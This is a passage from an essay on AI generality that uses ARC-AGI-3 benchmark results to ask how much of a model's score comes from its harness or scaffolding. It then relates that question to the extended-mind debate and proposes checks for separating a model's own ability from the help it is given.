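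The amount of scaffolding is a poor guide to whether a system is general. The source of the useful content matters more. A word processor is an enormous program that helps people write letters, novels and contracts, but it contains none of their text. A slip of paper with one number on it can hold the whole answer to an exam question.

Some scaffolding only preserves the solver's own work. If an invigilator wiped a student's page after every line, the student would fail long calculations she knows how to do. Letting her keep the page would raise her marks without teaching her any mathematics. Other scaffolding supplies somebody else's solution. If the student copies from an answer key, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the key. A solver can also build scaffolding for itself, as a student does when she writes a program to check her calculations. The program does part of the work, but she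 had to understand the problem to write it.

Real cases are often mixed. A notebook with printed headings such as "goal", "rules so far" and "next plan" leaves the solver to fill in the answers, but the headings are advice from someone who had an idea of what the problem would need.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because researchers have run the same models on it with different scaffolding. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games, 55 private ones for testing commercial models, and another 55 for a competition. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

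Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Like the older ARC puzzles, the games rely only on Core Knowledge, so they avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This partly answers the complaint that anyone can merge two problem classes by describing them as one, because a program that merely joins two unrelated solutions saves almost no length.

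A player's score depends on the number of actions it takes. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and the player needs a, the score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human figure. Thinking and running programs don't count as actions. A player that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent for the level. Official runs stop at five times the human figure, so a level completed at the last moment earns 4 per cent.

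Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the sixth has six times the weight of the first. Suppose a model matches people on the first four levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fifth and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or 54 per cent, although it finished five of the six levels.

Counting actions penalises a player that presses keys until something works. It also brings the benchmark closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, because each action gives the player more experience of the game.

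### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize recruited nearly 500 members of the public and gave them one attempt at each game they played. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's count. That made luck too important, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route.

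The slogan that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people finished each one. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on those games. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck on it, so a model that scores 100 per cent is well ahead of the average person.

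### Why the paper discounts special harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50 per cent. The prompt contained little more than a statement that the model was playing a game and should win, and the harness carried the model's last reply forward to the next turn.

*ARC-AGI-3* warns against two ways of improving on this. Developers could prepare a system for particular public games, or they could prepare it for games of this general type by training it on thousands of imitations or putting strategies into its harness. Either way, the score would partly measure the developers' intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. It resembles Block's conversation machine but is small enough to build. The paper argues that official scores should resemble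 those of a person who arrives at the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

The paper also reports an experiment in which researchers built harnesses using three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0 on bp35. The paper concludes that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

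The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to one unseen game. It failed on the other, which most people also fail to finish. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 50.2 per cent for the same Duke team on the whole public set. Even if the team's system had scored 100 per cent on the original three games, it would have averaged about 43 per cent on the other 22, though the team may have improved the harness after seeing more of the games. The harness mainly let the model use small programs to search its own record of play, which could plausibly help with many games.

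### Giving GPT-5.6 Sol its memory back

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test that left much less room for human knowledge of the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. After OpenAI changed two settings, the model scored 38.3 per cent and produced about a sixth as much output.

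The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. That is room for at most about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, while people needed about 50 actions to complete one level of the game vc33. The start of such a level could therefore be missing from the record by the time the model reached the end.

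OpenAI kept the reasoning from turn to turn and, instead of deleting old material, used compaction, which replaces a record that has grown too long with a summary. The company uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them. Neither setting contains anything about the games. They are like the student's page of working, except that compaction also requires choosing what to keep.

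ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the two sides were measuring different things. A common setup is better for ranking models, but it shows less about what a model can do in practice than the model's usual setup does.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

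In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on the 55 private games for commercial models. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model select which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

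| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning.

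That is true of the two settings, but it doesn't follow that the harness did the thinking. With the effort set to "none", a model can still work things out in the messages it writes, and the adapter presumably keeps those messages available. The setting is also an unreliable measure of how much a model thinks, since with the Standard harness Astra did twice as well on "none" as on "low".

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than even a model that could finish the games. It found instead that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

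In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" in its notes, using a shorthand it had invented while playing. Its few symbols represent what matters in a picture of 4,096 cells. On the compact-structure view, this is better evidence of intelligence than a high score, because it shows the model making a short description and then planning with it.

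ARC Prize also gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added three more for fighting guards, predicting the movements of patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools because the human testers had no computer to program, and this is right for a comparison with people. But Astra wrote the tools itself after seeing the problem, and the harness provided only a general place to write them, so they count towards Astra's own ability in a way that a ready-made maze solver would not.

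Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was pleased that the model built explicit symbolic descriptions but thought the key question was how robust this ability is.

Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and, in November, 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. It gives one score per model without naming the harness, so these figures don't show whether the Standard harness still lowers the best models' scores. Smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles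 but only 2.55 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Separating the model from the harness

The results for Sol and Astra allow a rough comparison.

| | Standard setup | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% on public games, 7.8% on private games | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on private games | 99.9% on private games |

Both models improved a great deal when they could keep their own work, so reporting 99.9 per cent for "Astra" without mentioning this help leaves out something important. But with similar help, Sol scored less than half as much as Astra. If the adapter contained the solutions, Sol should have come much closer.

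The test sets differ, and OpenAI's setup may not match ARC Prize's adapter in every detail. But the difference in test sets probably favours Sol, because the private games are harder and Sol did worse on them with the official harness, so Astra's lead would probably be larger on equal terms.

Astra's lower score still reflects a weakness in managing its own records. It could have written down everything it was going to need, but it often didn't. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and a resourceful person with a failing memory would learn to take better notes. The score of 62.7 per cent suggests that Astra kept notes fairly well but not reliably. This weakness doesn't mean that the rest of its score came from someone else's knowledge of the games.

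Human knowledge can also get in through training. A developer could train a model on many imitation games, and comparing harnesses would not detect this because the preparation would be in the model itself. Astra's two scores do not rule this out.

Claims from companies that make harnesses need more care. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, achieved with Claude Opus 5, with the model's official 30.16 per cent and credits the harness with the difference. But the company's score covers 25 games, the number in the public set, while official scores come from harder private games that developers can't study. The choice of games probably accounts for some of the 70-point difference. The harness looks fairly general. It gave Opus 5 a log of past moves and basic tools for searching files, and the model wrote 734 scripts.

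The software company Agno claims a large improvement from scaffolding that contained solutions. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Google's small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 per cent after it received manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. Without them, according to Agno, it scored 37.33 per cent and produced three times as much output. Although no human wrote the manuals, most of the improvement still came from outside Gemini, which contributed by understanding and following them.

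### Where a mind ends

The argument over Astra's harness resembles an older one in philosophy. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that parts of a mind can lie outside the head. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, he believed it before he opened the notebook.

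Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to every book on the shelf. Otto's notebook qualifies because he relies on it constantly, can get at its contents easily and trusts them without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

Astra's stored reasoning meets these conditions fairly well. It is always available, the model routinely uses it, and the model produced it. The manuals Gemini received fail the last condition because they contain conclusions Gemini had never reached.

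Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a system with being part of it. In one of their examples, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes. The strip and the room affect each other, but the bending doesn't spread into the room. Likewise, Otto's notebook and his thinking affect each other, but no thinking happens in the notebook. They also hold that thoughts have meaning of their own, while marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on a meaning.

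Accused of making notebooks and pencils into thinkers, Clark answers that nobody claims a notebook thinks by itself. A single neuron doesn't think either, and the question is whether the notebook belongs to a larger system that does. This seems a fair answer, but it leaves open which larger system to choose. Adams and Aizawa are right that constant interaction can't be enough, because otherwise the heater, the room and the weather would all be parts of the thermostat.

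We can measure generality without settling this dispute. Adams and Aizawa could agree with Clark about which places Otto can find with his notebook and which he can't find without it. They would disagree only about whether to describe the places he finds with the notebook as what his mind can do or as what his mind can do with a tool. Similarly, "Astra scores 62.7 per cent with notes and 99.9 per cent with its reasoning preserved" is a complete statement of the facts. The dispute becomes misleading only when someone reports a system's score without saying what the system includes.

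### What people owe to language and institutions

Any rule we adopt for machines should also apply to people, who depend on scaffolding more than any other animal. Few of us can multiply two eight-digit numbers in our heads, but most of us can do it with a pencil, numerals and a method learned at school, all of which other people invented.

*What General Intelligence Requires* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human intelligence is distinctive because we learn from one another so accurately that knowledge builds up over generations. On his account, the unit of adaptive intelligence is a "collective brain" rather than an individual mind. The paper concludes that even one person's intelligence has collective preconditions, including institutions that preserve and pass on what others have learned.

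If outside support disqualified a system from being general, no educated adult would qualify, because education is outside support. A child who grew up without language might still learn a great deal, but we usually have a schooled adult in mind when we call humans generally intelligent. The testers who played ARC-AGI-3 without tools had already spent years being taught to follow rules, look for goals and talk themselves through a problem.

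Much of culture is also a store of other people's solutions, such as recipes, medical guidelines and multiplication tables. Someone who follows a recipe exactly deserves about as much credit for the dish as Gemini does for what it achieves by following a manual. A person is more than a recipe-follower if they can choose among recipes, change one when an ingredient is missing and write down a better version. Humanity as a whole had nobody to copy from. It built its own languages, sciences and courts and rebuilt them when circumstances changed, so the group deserves the credit even when no single member does.

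This suggests a standard for AI systems. They may use scaffolding, but we need to know whether they could keep going if the people who supply it stopped helping.

### Three checks

Researchers can test what scaffolding contributes by keeping the scaffold fixed and swapping in a weaker solver. If the weaker solver does nearly as well as the stronger one, the scaffold probably contains the solutions. The harness that replays human moves would get the same score with no model in it. Gemini with GPT-5.6's manuals also comes close to a perfect score, as we would expect if the manuals hold most of what a player needs. The gap between Sol's 38.3 per cent and Astra's 99.9 per cent suggests that their scaffold does not contain the solutions.

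However, a scaffold may contain solutions even when the gap between solvers is large. A textbook of worked answers in Latin, for example, would help only the students who read Latin. Someone therefore also has to read the scaffold to check for solutions.

Researchers can also swap the scaffold while keeping the model. If a model succeeds with only one scaffold, its ability may depend on what that scaffold's designers knew. Astra does far better than Sol with either scaffold, so its lead doesn't come from one of them, although its score depends heavily on which one it uses.

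This check is unfair if the replacement scaffold also takes away the solver's memory. The scaffolds should preserve the solver's own work equally well and differ in their other features. They also shouldn't simply be weak. ARC Prize tried OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program with memory and the ability to run code, and it scored 5.2 per cent on the public games, so these features are not enough by themselves for a high score.

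The most informative check is to change the problem class and let only the system itself rebuild the scaffold. This applies the idea behind the transfer test to the solver and its scaffolding together, and would work just as well for a group of narrow agents. A harness with a built-in maze solver would fail when the problems changed from mazes to accounting, unless the system detected that the maze solver was useless and wrote something better.

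Some harnesses already try to rebuild themselves. *Continual Harness*, by Karten, describes one that rewrites its own instructions, memory and tools after lost games, after completed levels and at regular intervals. It rates each remembered rule from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for one repeatedly confirmed in play. Karten's team tested it on the public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the community leaderboard lists a score of 20.5 per cent. The model had scored 0.40 per cent at launch, but that was again on a different set, the private games. People designed the rewriting procedure, but nobody had to add a new strategy for each game.

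ARC-AGI-3 is a mild version of the third check. The 55 private games differ from one another according to the designers' own test, and nobody adjusted the adapter between them. Astra passed almost perfectly. But every game has a grid, a few keys and a definite way to win, so the adapter never had to handle a very different kind of task.

Giving a model a robot to control is a much bigger change. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which language models wrote programs to control a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself, and was then tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none of them put any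 laundry into the washing machine.

This test lets the models make their own scaffolding, as the third check requires, but the task stays the same when the room changes. The researchers also supplied a controller that kept the robot balanced. The failures with laundry may come more from poor hand control than from poor understanding, just as the rats in Warren's comparison may have had trouble seeing the objects.

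Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with improved ones, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The improved controls let Astra change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Robocurve introduced them, using tools developed with OpenAI's Codex, so this is the kind of help the third check rules out. If Astra had noticed during the task that it was too slow and had written the new controls itself, the same improvement would have counted in its favour.

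In a stricter experiment, people would stop changing or adding to the system after the last ARC-AGI-3 game. The system would then get the robot, a set of company accounts and a broken pump, with time to practise and permission to write any tools it wanted. If it learned to handle all of them, the combination of model and scaffolding would have a strong claim to be general, whether or not we count the scaffolding as part of its mind.
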